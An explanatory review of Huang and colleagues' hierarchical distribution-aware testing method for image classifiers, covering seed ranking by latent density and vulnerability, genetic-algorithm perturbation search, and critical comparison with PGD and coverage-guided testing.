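# Hierarchical distribution-aware testing of deep learning, by Wei Huang, Xiaowei Huang and colleagues

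## Why the authors object to testing that ignores the data distribution

Hierarchical distribution-aware (HDA) testing is a method for finding inputs that make an image classifier fail. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible label, such as "cat", "truck" or the digit 7. It predicts the label with the highest score. Classifiers that do well on ordinary test pictures can still fail when someone changes a picture very slightly, and researchers have built many tools that search for such changes. HDA testing focuses the search on failures that users are likely to encounter.

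Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, which ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology published online in 2023 and in print in 2024. The authors are Wei Huang (Purple Mountain Laboratories in China and the University of Liverpool), Xingyu Zhao (University of Warwick), Alec Banks and Victoria Cox (the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, or Dstl) and Xiaowei Huang (Liverpool). Dstl supported the work through a project on safety arguments for autonomous underwater vehicles that learn, and British and European research funders also contributed. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the UK Ministry of Defence.

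### How testers find failures

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the model labels differently from the original. To find one, a tester starts from a real image with a known label, called the test seed, and searches near it, usually inside a norm ball. Here, the ball contains every image whose pixels each differ from the seed's by at most a radius r. Every image in the ball should get the seed's label, so any image that the model labels differently is a failure.

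This testing works only if every image in the ball has the same true label as the seed, because nobody will label thousands of altered images by hand. Huang and colleagues rely on r-separation, the observation that images with different true labels in a given dataset are at least 2r apart. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they set r to 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

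The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It requires access to the network's internals. A network has a loss, a number that grows as its scores move away from the right label, and the gradient of the loss shows which way to change each pixel to make it grow. PGD moves every pixel a small fixed step α in that direction, brings the image back inside the norm ball if it has strayed out, and repeats:

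x_{t+1} = Π[ x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ]

Here x_t is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss and Π is the operation that returns the image to the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

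Coverage-guided testing comes from ordinary software engineering, where testers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. That measure is nearly useless for neural networks. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most systems a single random input could run 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output passes a threshold on at least one test. Their tool takes a seed input and several networks that do the same job, then alters the seed by gradient steps until the networks disagree and more neurons fire. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so testers can find errors without labelling the inputs.

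Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers for *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They report that most later tools repeatedly mutate some seeds, measure coverage, and use the result to pick the next seeds and mutations. This approach assumes that higher coverage reveals more errors, but Guo and colleagues still list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

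### The two complaints

Huang and colleagues object that existing attack and testing methods generally do not account for how often the inputs they find would occur in use. They add that the altered images often look too unnatural to occur in real life. They argue that developers, who can run only a limited number of tests and repairs, therefore use many of them on failures that users will rarely or never encounter.

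The complaint about frequency is a little too broad. PGD and coverage tools usually start from seeds that the tester picks at random from the test set, so the seeds already follow that set's distribution. But the tools themselves don't favor common inputs over rare ones. The complaint about appearance applies to PGD because its update rule seeks only a higher loss, with no extra penalty for changes that people can see. However, DeepXplore had already addressed naturalness by letting users impose constraints, such as realistic changes of lighting, to keep the altered images plausible.

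The frequency argument goes back to *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with the HDA paper. It centres on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that a system will receive in use. An operational adversarial example is one that has a relatively high chance of occurring under that profile. This is a stricter requirement than looking natural. A photograph of a clown looks natural, but a program that sorts faces from cars may go years without receiving one.

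Zhao and colleagues support the point with a 1984 study of conventional software by E. N. Adams. Adams found that about a third of the bugs in some systems would have taken 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear. Even if testers found and fixed many of these bugs, users would notice almost no difference.

### Debug testing and operational testing

This dispute predates deep learning. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguished debug testing from operational testing. In debug testing, testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble. In operational testing, they draw inputs from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs expected in use, and observe any failures. Debug testing may find more bugs, but it wastes effort if those bugs rarely matter. Operational testing tends to find the frequent failures first, and because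 its sample is representative, testers can also use it to estimate the software's reliability.

Frankl and colleagues compared debug testing with operational testing by how reliable the software was after testers had fixed every failure they found. Each method produced more reliable software in some cases. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, Pizza and Strigini (1998) concluded that debug methods which detect many faults may still be "vastly inferior" unless they tend to find the important ones.

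Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) applied the argument to neural networks in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*. They called testing that ignores the context of use "meaningless" and worked on estimating a network's accuracy in the field from a small number of labelled examples. They also doubted that any single failing input helps much in debugging a network, which is as much an objection to HDA testing as to PGD.

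Zhao and colleagues accepted that pure operational testing is inefficient at finding bugs, so they still searched for failures but used the operational profile to decide where to search. HDA testing adopts this compromise. Its drawback is that a tester who deliberately looks in weak spots cannot estimate the system's reliability from the number of failures found, so the 2021 plan included reliability assessment as a separate step.

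There is also a case for deliberately testing rare inputs. Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to find corner cases, and they cite the crash of a Tesla whose autopilot failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky. Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, holds that methods that do not systematically try diverse and rare inputs are inadequate to ensure reliability, even though her framework models the data distribution. Frankl and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they measured a bug's importance only by how often it causes failures and ignored how severe those failures are.

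### Attackers do not follow the profile

The most obvious objection to distribution-aware testing concerns security. An attacker looks for one input that works, rather than sampling from the operational profile, and can then submit it as often as they like. A failure that would arise naturally once in a billion inputs is therefore as useful to them as any other. Mądry and colleagues wanted a guarantee against any such adversary within the norm ball, so they focused on the worst point in the ball rather than the typical one.

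Zhao and colleagues concede this, also in a footnote. They confine their work to benign inputs with perturbations from the natural environment, because attackers' behaviour is hard to model as a distribution over inputs. The critique therefore applies to reliability and gives no reason to stop running worst-case attacks on a malware filter or a face-recognition lock. Readers could easily miss this restriction, because the HDA paper does not repeat it and opens its abstract with "safety/security-critical applications".

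### Local and global robustness

Huang and colleagues express the argument about frequency in two definitions. Local robustness describes a single region η, normally the norm ball around one seed with label y:

R_l(η, y) = ∫ I(x) · p_l(x | x ∈ η) dx, taken over all x in η

I(x) equals 1 when the classifier gives x the label y, and 0 otherwise. The local distribution, p_l, describes how likely each image in the region is. R_l is the probability that an image drawn from the region gets the right label. PGD, by contrast, tests whether a search can find any failure in the region. A region may contain many adversarial examples and still have a local robustness of 0.9999 if those examples are improbable.

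Global robustness adds up the local values over all regions and weights each by its probability under the global distribution, p_g:

R_g = Σ p_g(x ∈ η) · R_l(η, y), summed over all regions η

The argument depends entirely on the weights. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has time to repair only one of two regions.

| | Region A (common) | Region B (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all inputs | 20% | 0.1% |
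| Local robustness before repair | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Local robustness after repair | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gain in global robustness | 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.008 | 0.001 × 0.49 = 0.00049 |

Region B is far weaker, so a tester who counts failures per test would start with it. But over 100,000 inputs in use, repairing A prevents 800 errors, while repairing B prevents 49 and could prevent at most 50.

Global robustness has no term for harm. In the same example, if one error in B did 20 times as much harm as one error in A, repairing B would be the better choice, since 49 × 20 is 980. A developer who cares about severity would have to add such a term or do the calculation separately for each class of failure, as Frankl and colleagues suggested for their own results.

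### Earlier attempts to use the distribution

Other researchers had already tried to account for the data distribution in testing, and Huang and colleagues sort their methods into two kinds. Both rely on generative models, often a variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and another rebuilds an image from such a list. The space of possible lists is called the latent space, and images with similar features lie near each other in it.

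Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, 2021) used a generative model to filter out invalid tests. They trained a VAE on the classifier's training data and computed the probability that it would reproduce each test image. They chose the threshold that best separated the training dataset from an unrelated one, and treated any image below it as invalid. On average, 42% of the tests from three earlier tools, including DeepXplore, were invalid. These tests also distorted the coverage figures. In one example, adding invalid DeepXplore inputs raised neuron coverage from 0.692 to 0.808, so selecting tests for coverage could favor invalid ones.

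Huang and colleagues call this approach out-of-distribution-aware (OODA) testing because it excludes outliers but does not rank the remaining inputs. An image just above the threshold counts as much as one from the densest part of the data. The label is slightly too narrow for the work of Dola and colleagues, who also used the VAE's density in the search itself to generate tests that increased it. But they did not use the distribution to choose the starting seeds.

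The second kind draws tests directly from the latent space. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) trained a VAE that also takes a label as input. Their procedure picks a label and a point in the latent space, decodes them into a new image, and records a failure if the classifier predicts a different label. The points can be chosen at random or by searching for ones that make the classifier uncertain while staying near the well-populated centre of the space.

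Huang and colleagues call this feature-only distribution-aware (FODA) testing and find two faults in it. Compression loses fine pixel detail, so the method can vary the shape of a digit but cannot examine small perturbations of a given picture. The method also doesn't keep the new image within a norm ball, so the image's true label may be in doubt. They show an altered 7 that looks like a 1, and a classifier would be right to label it a 1. The first fault matters only for testing small perturbations, and Byun and colleagues wanted new pictures. The second is harder to dismiss, because Byun and colleagues themselves observe that where fours and nines overlap in the latent space, a decoded image may look like both.

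### One distribution in two parts

HDA testing tries to keep the features and the pixels by splitting the distribution of inputs in two:

p(x) = ∫ p_l(x | x ∈ η_z) · p_g(x ∈ η_z) dz

Here z is a point in the latent space, representing a particular set of features, and η_z is the region of images that share those features. The global distribution p_g gives the probability that an image falls in that region, and the local distribution p_l gives the probability of each image within it. A tester can use p_g to decide where to test and p_l to decide how to alter the image.

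The equation is exact only if the regions cover the whole space of images without overlapping. The method actually searches norm balls, which are tiny cubes around individual seeds with large gaps between them. The equation is therefore better read as a plan for dividing the work than as a quantity that anyone computes.

The global and local parts both need substitutes for distributions that nobody can observe directly. For the global part, Huang and colleagues use the training data and assume that future inputs will follow the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2021 that the two commonly differ, because developers tend to balance the classes in their training data regardless of how often each class occurs in real use. For the local part, Huang and colleagues score how closely an altered image resembles its seed. They acknowledge that these scores are indicators and not the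 true local distribution.

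## Choosing which inputs to test around

HDA testing ranks the available images before choosing seeds, the images to test around. It uses two numbers, one for how common an image's features are in the data and one for how vulnerable the classifier seems to small changes to that image. If seeds were drawn at random, much of the testing would be around images that the classifier handles well.

### Estimating how common an image is

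A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and even a large dataset leaves almost all of the space of possible images empty, so density estimates in that space are unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder on the training images and use its encoder to compress each image to between 4 and 32 numbers. They never use the decoder to create tests, so the seeds are always real images.

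The encoder returns a small bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud for each image, with a centre μ_i and a spread σ_i. Kernel density estimation turns these clouds into a density by averaging their heights at any point z of the latent space:

p_g(x ∈ η_z) ∝ Pr(z) ≈ (1/n) · Σ K_{h_i}(z − μ_i), with h_i = σ_i

Here n is the number of training images and K_{h_i} is a bell curve of width h_i, called the bandwidth. Analysts normally have to choose the bandwidth themselves, but Huang and colleagues take it from the encoder, so each image has its own.

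The density is high where many clouds overlap. It can also be high where there are just a few very narrow clouds, because a bell curve gets taller as it narrows. In eight dimensions, halving the width in every direction makes the peak 256 times higher. An image may therefore score high because the encoder places it very precisely, rather than because many images resemble it.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that kernel density estimation works poorly in many dimensions, but they think their compressed data has few enough. This is easier to accept when there are 4 or 8 dimensions than when there are 32.

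### Predicting weakness without measuring it

One way to find weak regions is to measure the local robustness R_l around every candidate seed. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) shows how to do this even when failures are extremely rare. Its estimator starts with random images from the norm ball and keeps the 10% that come closest to failing. It copies those images, moves the copies at random without letting them move further from failure, and again keeps the closest 10%. If the kept images fail after six rounds, the failure probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

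Each estimate took a few minutes on small networks. At three minutes per image, a test set of 10,000 images would take about three weeks. The estimator also produces failing images as a by-product, so a tester who ran it on every candidate would already have done the testing that the ranking was supposed to guide. Huang and colleagues call this a paradox, and they avoid it by predicting robustness from scores computed quickly from only the seed or the network's outputs.

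The gradient score builds on the prediction loss J, which compares the score f_y of the correct label with the best score among the other labels:

J(f(x), y) = max over i ≠ y of [ f_i(x) − f_y(x) ]

J is negative while the correct label leads and positive once another label overtakes it. The gradient score is the largest entry, ignoring signs, in the gradient of J with respect to the pixels:

S_grad = ‖∇ₓ J(f(x), y)‖_∞

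A large value means that changing a single pixel slightly can shift J a lot. Computing it requires access to the network's internals.

The separation score needs only the outputs. It compares the seed's list of label scores with those of every image x̂ that has a different label ŷ, and records the distance to the nearest one:

S_sep = min over x̂ with ŷ ≠ y of ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖_∞

A small separation means that the network barely distinguishes the seed from some image of another class.

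The gradient score is a rough choice for this kind of norm ball. An attacker may change every pixel by up to r, which for small r can raise J by about r times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The score uses only the largest entry, so images with many moderately sensitive pixels score too low. It also doesn't account for how far ahead the correct label is before the attack.

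### Ranking the seeds

Huang and colleagues compute the density and one indicator for every image in the test set, rescale both to the same range, multiply them, and keep the k images with the highest products, where k depends on the budget. Multiplying the two follows the 2021 reliability model of Zhao and colleagues, which weights each region's robustness by its probability in use.

A small separation means high vulnerability, so a tester must invert the separation score before multiplying. The published procedure leaves out this step. The example below uses four invented digits and calculates vulnerability as 1 minus the rescaled separation.

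| Seed | Density | Separation | Vulnerability | Density × vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a clear, ordinary 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| B: a common 4 that resembles a 9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.490 |
| C: a strangely drawn 7 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| D: a fairly common 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.200 |

With k = 2, the tester would choose B and D. Seed C is too unusual to be chosen, even though it is the most vulnerable, and the tester would also leave out A, the most common seed, because it is too safe. Without the inversion, A, the safest image, would come first with 0.855 and get the most testing effort.

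Ideally, the ranking would multiply density by the actual failure probability, since that product is a region's contribution to failures in use. But failure probabilities can differ between images by factors of billions, and a score rescaled to between 0 and 1 cannot preserve such ratios. The ranking therefore probably gives density too much weight.

### The experimental set-up

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five standard image datasets, each with a different network architecture. They trained ten models per dataset from different random starting weights, so the spread in their results reflects chance in training but not differences in the data. For later comparisons, they also trained more robust versions on PGD-altered images. This adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

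| Dataset | Content | Network | Radius r | Latent numbers | Test accuracy, normal training | Test accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | LeNet5 | 0.1 | 8 | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, in grey | AlexNet | 0.08 | 4 | 90.7% | 85.1% |
| SVHN | House numbers in street photographs | VGG11 | 0.03 | 4 | 94.9% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | ResNet20 | 0.03 | 8 | 88.3% | 76.4% |
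| CelebA | Celebrity faces | MobileNetV1 | 0.05 | 32 | 90.8% | 79.7% |

The pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, except for CelebA's, which measure 64 by 64. These were small models even in 2023.

### Does the density capture the content of the images?

Huang and colleagues first compared their encoder with principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that compresses data by keeping the directions in which it varies most. They clustered the compressed images and checked how well the clusters matched the true classes, using the V-measure, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match).

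They then tested the density itself. They drew 1,000 points from it, decoded them into images and compared these with the training images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID normally uses Inception-v3, a network already trained on photographs, to turn each image into a list of features. It then compares the mean m and the covariance matrix C of the features in the two sets:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( C + C′ − 2(C^{1/2} C′ C^{1/2})^{1/2} )

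Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical means and covariances give a score of 0, and lower scores mean more similar sets. As a baseline, the authors drew points uniformly from the latent space.

| Dataset | V-measure, PCA | V-measure, encoder | FID, fitted density | FID, uniform points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.507 | 0.565 | 0.395 | 13.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.508 | 0.594 | 0.936 | 90.2 |
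| SVHN | 0.007 | about 0.01 | 0.961 | 141.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.085 | 0.105 | 0.285 | 12.1 |
| CelebA | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.231 | 8.9 |

The encoder beats PCA on every dataset, but both do badly on the colour datasets. On SVHN, the clusters are almost unrelated to the digit shown. Four numbers may instead capture the background colour and lighting, so a "common" SVHN image would be one with common colours. Clustering is an imperfect test because a class can form a long or broken shape in the latent space. Still, these results give little reason to think that the density reflects content on SVHN, CIFAR-10 or CelebA.

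The FID results look much better than the baseline's, but the baseline is weak because it draws points uniformly from the latent space, and these often land where there are no images. VAE training pulls the encoded images towards a standard normal distribution, so points drawn from that distribution would have been a stronger baseline.

The scores are also suspiciously low. Images rebuilt from eight numbers lose most of their detail, yet they score 0.285 on CIFAR-10. In the authors' later experiments, CIFAR-10 pictures with barely visible changes score about 66. The smaller samples in those experiments tend to raise FID, but the gap is so large that the two sets of scores probably used features from different networks. For the grey datasets, the later experiments used the authors' VAE in place of Inception-v3. If they also used it here, the test mainly shows that the density reproduces the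 encoder's output.

### Do the indicators predict robustness?

To test the indicators, Huang and colleagues picked 1,000 random test images from each dataset and used Webb and colleagues' estimator to measure the robustness around each image. They then correlated each indicator with log(1 − R_l), where 1 − R_l is the failure probability. As expected, the failure probability tended to rise with the gradient and fall with the separation.

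The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 in absolute value. Separation did significantly better on CIFAR-10 (0.668 against 0.603) and CelebA (0.728 against 0.639), while the gradient did significantly better on MNIST (0.631 against 0.564). Huang and colleagues chose separation for the remaining experiments, which also keeps the method usable without access to the network's internals.

Correlations of this size are useful for ranking, but a straight-line prediction from one indicator accounts for only 32% to 62% of the variation (the squared correlation). The estimator stopped once the logarithm fell to −70, so very robust images all received the same value. Huang and colleagues expect the true correlations to be higher, which is plausible, but nobody can check this from the truncated values.

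### Selected seeds against other seeds

The main test of the ranking compares 100 selected seeds with 100 random ones, with results averaged over 100 repetitions. Huang and colleagues report log(1 − R_l) without stating the base. Webb and colleagues give their cut-off as exp(−250), which implies natural logarithms, and the conversions below assume the same base.

| Dataset | log(1 − R_l), random | log(1 − R_l), selected | Failure probability, random | Failure probability, selected | Density, selected relative to random |
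|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −64.67 | −22.12 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.6 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | −14.98 | −1.24 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 29% | 6.8 times |
| SVHN | −53.34 | −8.27 | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.026% | 4.1 times |
| CIFAR-10 | −13.77 | −2.49 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.3% | 12 times |
| CelebA | −17.68 | −1.59 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 20% | 3.5 times |

On CIFAR-10, the typical failure probability is about one in a million around random seeds and about one in twelve around selected seeds. These figures are geometric means, because the authors averaged logarithms. The ordinary average for random seeds could be much higher, since a few images with very high failure probabilities would dominate it. The figures also assume natural logarithms. If the base were 10, they would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 0.3%, and failures would still be far more likely around the selected seeds.

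The higher density is expected because the method selects for it, but the lower robustness is evidence for the method, since Huang and colleagues measured robustness separately from the indicator. They did not test seeds chosen by density alone or by separation alone, so the results don't show how much each criterion contributes.

The MNIST figure fits poorly with the argument about frequency, because even around the selected seeds, a random change causes a failure only about once in four billion tries. An attack can still find failures there, but by the paper's reasoning, almost no user would encounter them through random noise.

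Huang and colleagues also compared their seeds with those from two established selection methods. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) favours inputs whose internal activations in the network are far from those of training examples of their predicted class and close to those of another class. DeepGini favours inputs for which the network spreads its probability most evenly over the labels. In their experiments, both methods selected seeds about as robust as random ones. On MNIST, the average logarithms were −64.59 for DSA and −65.16 for DeepGini, compared with −64.67 for random seeds.

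That is hard to reconcile with later evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts*, tested DSA and DeepGini on MNIST with the same type of network. On average, the network misclassified 48% of the images that DSA selected and 41% of those that DeepGini selected, compared with under 1% of randomly selected images. Around an image that the network already misclassifies, the failure probability is usually close to 1, so its logarithm is close to 0. If half of the DSA seeds were like that, the average logarithm across all DSA seeds could not fall much below −35.

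Huang and colleagues may have removed misclassified seeds first, as they say they did where necessary in later experiments. But the remaining seeds should still lie near a decision boundary, where small changes flip the label. The authors attribute the poor results to misclassified seeds usually being out of distribution. That could explain the seeds' low density, but not their high robustness.

### The densest images are not typical ones

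Huang and colleagues describe the regions around their seeds as "much more representative of the data distribution" than those around random seeds. This confuses density with representativeness, because a random test image is already a draw from the distribution, while the top k images come from its peaks.

The difference grows with the number of dimensions. In an eight-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, a typical point lies about 2.8 standard deviations from the centre, where the density is only about 2% of its peak. Few points lie near the centre because that region has so little volume. Choosing the images with the highest density can therefore produce a set of unusually average pictures. They may also be near-copies of one another, because the ranking doesn't account for similarity.

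Weighting test images by density also counts frequency twice. Common kinds of image already appear more often in the test set, so a simple average of the failure probabilities around its images estimates the failure rate in use. The best argument for the extra weight is that repairing the model around one seed may also fix similar images, in which case a repair in a high-density area would help more future inputs than one in a low-density area. But that depends on how repairs generalise, which can't be determined from density alone.

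Zhang and colleagues show how far off an accuracy estimate can be when testers choose inputs where the model seems weak. In their classification experiments, accuracy on DSA's selections differed from accuracy on the whole test set by 73 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points for random selections. The experiments did not include HDA testing, but its seeds would have the same kind of bias.

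### When use differs from training

The ranking depends on the assumption that inputs in use will follow the training distribution, and Huang and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. Suppose that 4s like seed B are ten times rarer in use than in training. B's product should then be 0.049 instead of 0.490, which would move it from first place to third, just ahead of A. A developer who knows how common each class is in use could correct the density class by class. Changes within a class, such as a new style of handwriting, are harder to correct for because the training data may contain no examples of them.

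Wang, Xie and colleagues centred their objection to distribution-aware testing on this point in *DistXplore* (2023). They distinguish validity from familiarity, since a digit in unusual handwriting is a valid input to a digit classifier even if nothing like it appeared in training. They show recognisable images of digits and clothes that an earlier VAE-based filter rejects as invalid. Their criticism is of methods that discard such inputs, whereas HDA testing only ranks them low, but the result is much the same when k is small.

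Wang and colleagues instead search for whole sets of tests. They alter images of one class until the network's outputs for the set resemble its outputs for another class, and they can also aim for sets that differ from the training data in varied ways. One existing defence caught 66% of the resulting errors, compared with nearly all of those from adversarial attacks and earlier distribution-aware methods. The search therefore finds errors that are hard to detect, but Wang and colleagues can't tell how often users would encounter them because they have no estimate of the distribution of inputs in use either.

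The 2026 study is some evidence that searching for weak inputs still works after a shift. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods on images, film reviews and Android apps. They mixed ordinary test data with data that was corrupted, adversarial, newer or from another source, and also changed the class proportions. The methods' relative performance stayed largely the same, and DSA found the most errors in 21 of 22 classification settings.

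None of the 15 methods multiplies vulnerability by training density, so the study does not test that half of HDA testing. One of them, likelihood-based surprise adequacy, uses kernel density estimation for the opposite purpose, to select the inputs that look least like the training data. Retraining on those inputs raised accuracy by 4.46 points on average, slightly more than the 4.04 points from random selection.

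## Generating altered images around a chosen input

After choosing its seeds, HDA testing searches the norm ball around each one for images that the model mislabels, giving priority to those that look almost the same as the seed.

### How far the search may go

The radius of the ball is based on r-separation. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

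| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance | Usual attack radius | HDA radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.03 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three training images: a duplicated picture with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture.

When images of different classes are at least 2r apart, balls of radius r around them cannot overlap, so no altered image can get two labels. Huang and colleagues say they calculate r from the separation distance, but on these three datasets their values are the usual attack radii. These radii are well below half the distance between classes, so the choice is cautious.

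Separation has been observed in existing datasets, but it isn't guaranteed for every possible image. The distance is also a poor measure of differences in content, because it depends only on the pixel that changes most. Moving a handwritten 7 sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so the new image can be almost 1.0 away from the old one, although it is still a 7. The ball therefore includes faint noise and slight changes in brightness, but excludes most of the differences between real pictures of the same thing.

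### What the search optimises

For a seed x with label y, the search looks for an altered image x′ that solves

max over x′ of J(f(x′), y) + α · L(x, x′), subject to ‖x − x′‖_∞ ≤ r

J is the prediction loss, which is positive when a wrong label has the highest score. L is a visual-quality score that rises as x′ becomes more similar to x, and α sets its weight. Huang and colleagues tried three measures for L.

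Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared change over all n pixel values:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (x_i − x′_i)²

Lower is better, so the search uses its negative. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels, where MAX is the largest possible pixel value:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀( MAX / √MSE )

Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 decibels, while changing every pixel by 0.03 gives 0.0009 and about 30 decibels. PSNR always ranks images in the same order as MSE.

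The structural similarity index (SSIM) multiplies three comparisons, of brightness, contrast and structure:

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁) / (μ² + μ′² + c₁)] · [(2σσ′ + c₂) / (σ² + σ′² + c₂)] · [(σ_{xx′} + c₃) / (σσ′ + c₃)]

Here μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values of the two images, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, σ_{xx′} is their covariance, and the small constants c₁ to c₃ prevent division by zero. The score is 1 when the two images are identical.

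All three measures are formulas, and Huang and colleagues did not ask people to rate the images. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues warn that simple distance-based measures often do not capture the nuances of human perception.

### The two-step genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and adds random changes. It needs no gradients, so the tester only has to see the model's output scores. HDA testing runs it as follows:

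1. Start: make N copies of the seed and change each pixel by a random amount between −r and r.
2. Selection: compute J for every image. If most values are negative, choose parents by J alone. Otherwise, choose them by J + αL.
3. Crossover: pair the parents and exchange a random half of their pixels, which gives two children per pair.
4. Mutation: randomly alter some pixels of the children, without leaving the ball.
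5. Repeat from step 2 with the parents and children together. Stop after T rounds, or earlier if the best value of J + αL no longer rises.

The experiments used N = 1,000 and T = 500. At the end, the algorithm returns the images with the highest J + αL. Seeds with a higher density can get a larger share of these images.

The switch in step 2 deals with a conflict between the two goals, because smaller changes look better but are less likely to fool the model. A search that rewarded both goals from the start could settle on images that look good but don't fool the model.

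Take an invented population of five images, with α = 1 and L equal to 0 for a perfect copy. In the first round, suppose that J is negative for four of them, so the algorithm selects by J alone. Some rounds later, the population looks like this:

| Image | J | L | J + L | Rank by J | Rank by J + L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 4 | 2 |
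| D | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| E | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 5 | 3 |

Four of the five now fool the model, so the algorithm switches to J + L. Image A fools the model most strongly but falls to last place because its changes are the most visible. Image E rises to third even though it doesn't fool the model. If images like E become the majority of the population, most values of J turn negative again and the algorithm goes back to selecting by J alone.

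The published selection formula sets each image's chance of becoming a parent to its fitness divided by the total fitness. This only works if no fitness value is negative, but early values of J mostly are. When all values are negative, the worst images get the highest chances, and when the signs are mixed, some of the chances are negative. In the table above, the formula would give A, the worst image by J + L, a 42% chance and B, the best, no chance. The software presumably shifts or rescales the values first, but the paper doesn't mention this.

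### Does the switch help?

In the runs that Huang and colleagues plot, the best image fools the model in fewer than 200 rounds, and its visual quality then improves. They also compared the method with an ordinary genetic algorithm that uses J + αL throughout. SSIM was high only when α was large, but as α grew, the share of adversarial examples in the ordinary algorithm's population fell to zero, while the two-step version kept about 60%. That 60% is partly a result of the two-step rule, which stops rewarding quality whenever most of the population no longer fools the model.

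Adding a quality score lowered FID, which measures how much the altered images' features differ from the originals'. On CIFAR-10, FID was 96.4 with the loss alone, 76.3 with SSIM, 67.4 with PSNR and 65.7 with MSE. MSE and PSNR did not differ significantly on any dataset, as expected, because they rank images identically. SSIM did significantly worse than MSE on all five datasets, although the paper says it is often considered the more accurate measure of quality. All later comparisons use MSE.

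### Comparison with PGD and coverage-guided testing

Huang and colleagues ran each method on both random seeds and seeds chosen by their ranking. With the same selected seeds, the results were:

| Dataset | Seeds with a failure, PGD | Seeds with a failure, HDA | Seeds with a failure, coverage-guided | FID, PGD | FID, HDA | FID, coverage-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.5% | 67.6% | 3.0% | 0.696 | 0.042 | 0.804 |
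| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 100% | 48.5% | 1.351 | 0.016 | 1.816 |
| SVHN | 98.9% | 98.9% | 13.8% | 103.3 | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 44.9% | 98.6 | 65.8 | 90.5 |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 28.6% | 83.7 | 55.5 | 81.2 |

HDA testing finds failures for about as many seeds as PGD, except on MNIST, where it finds fewer. If each method used its default seeds, HDA testing would do better than PGD on MNIST, because PGD succeeds for only 42.2% of random seeds. HDA testing succeeds for even fewer random seeds, 20.8%. Ranking the seeds therefore helps both methods, and a tester could use the ranking with PGD alone.

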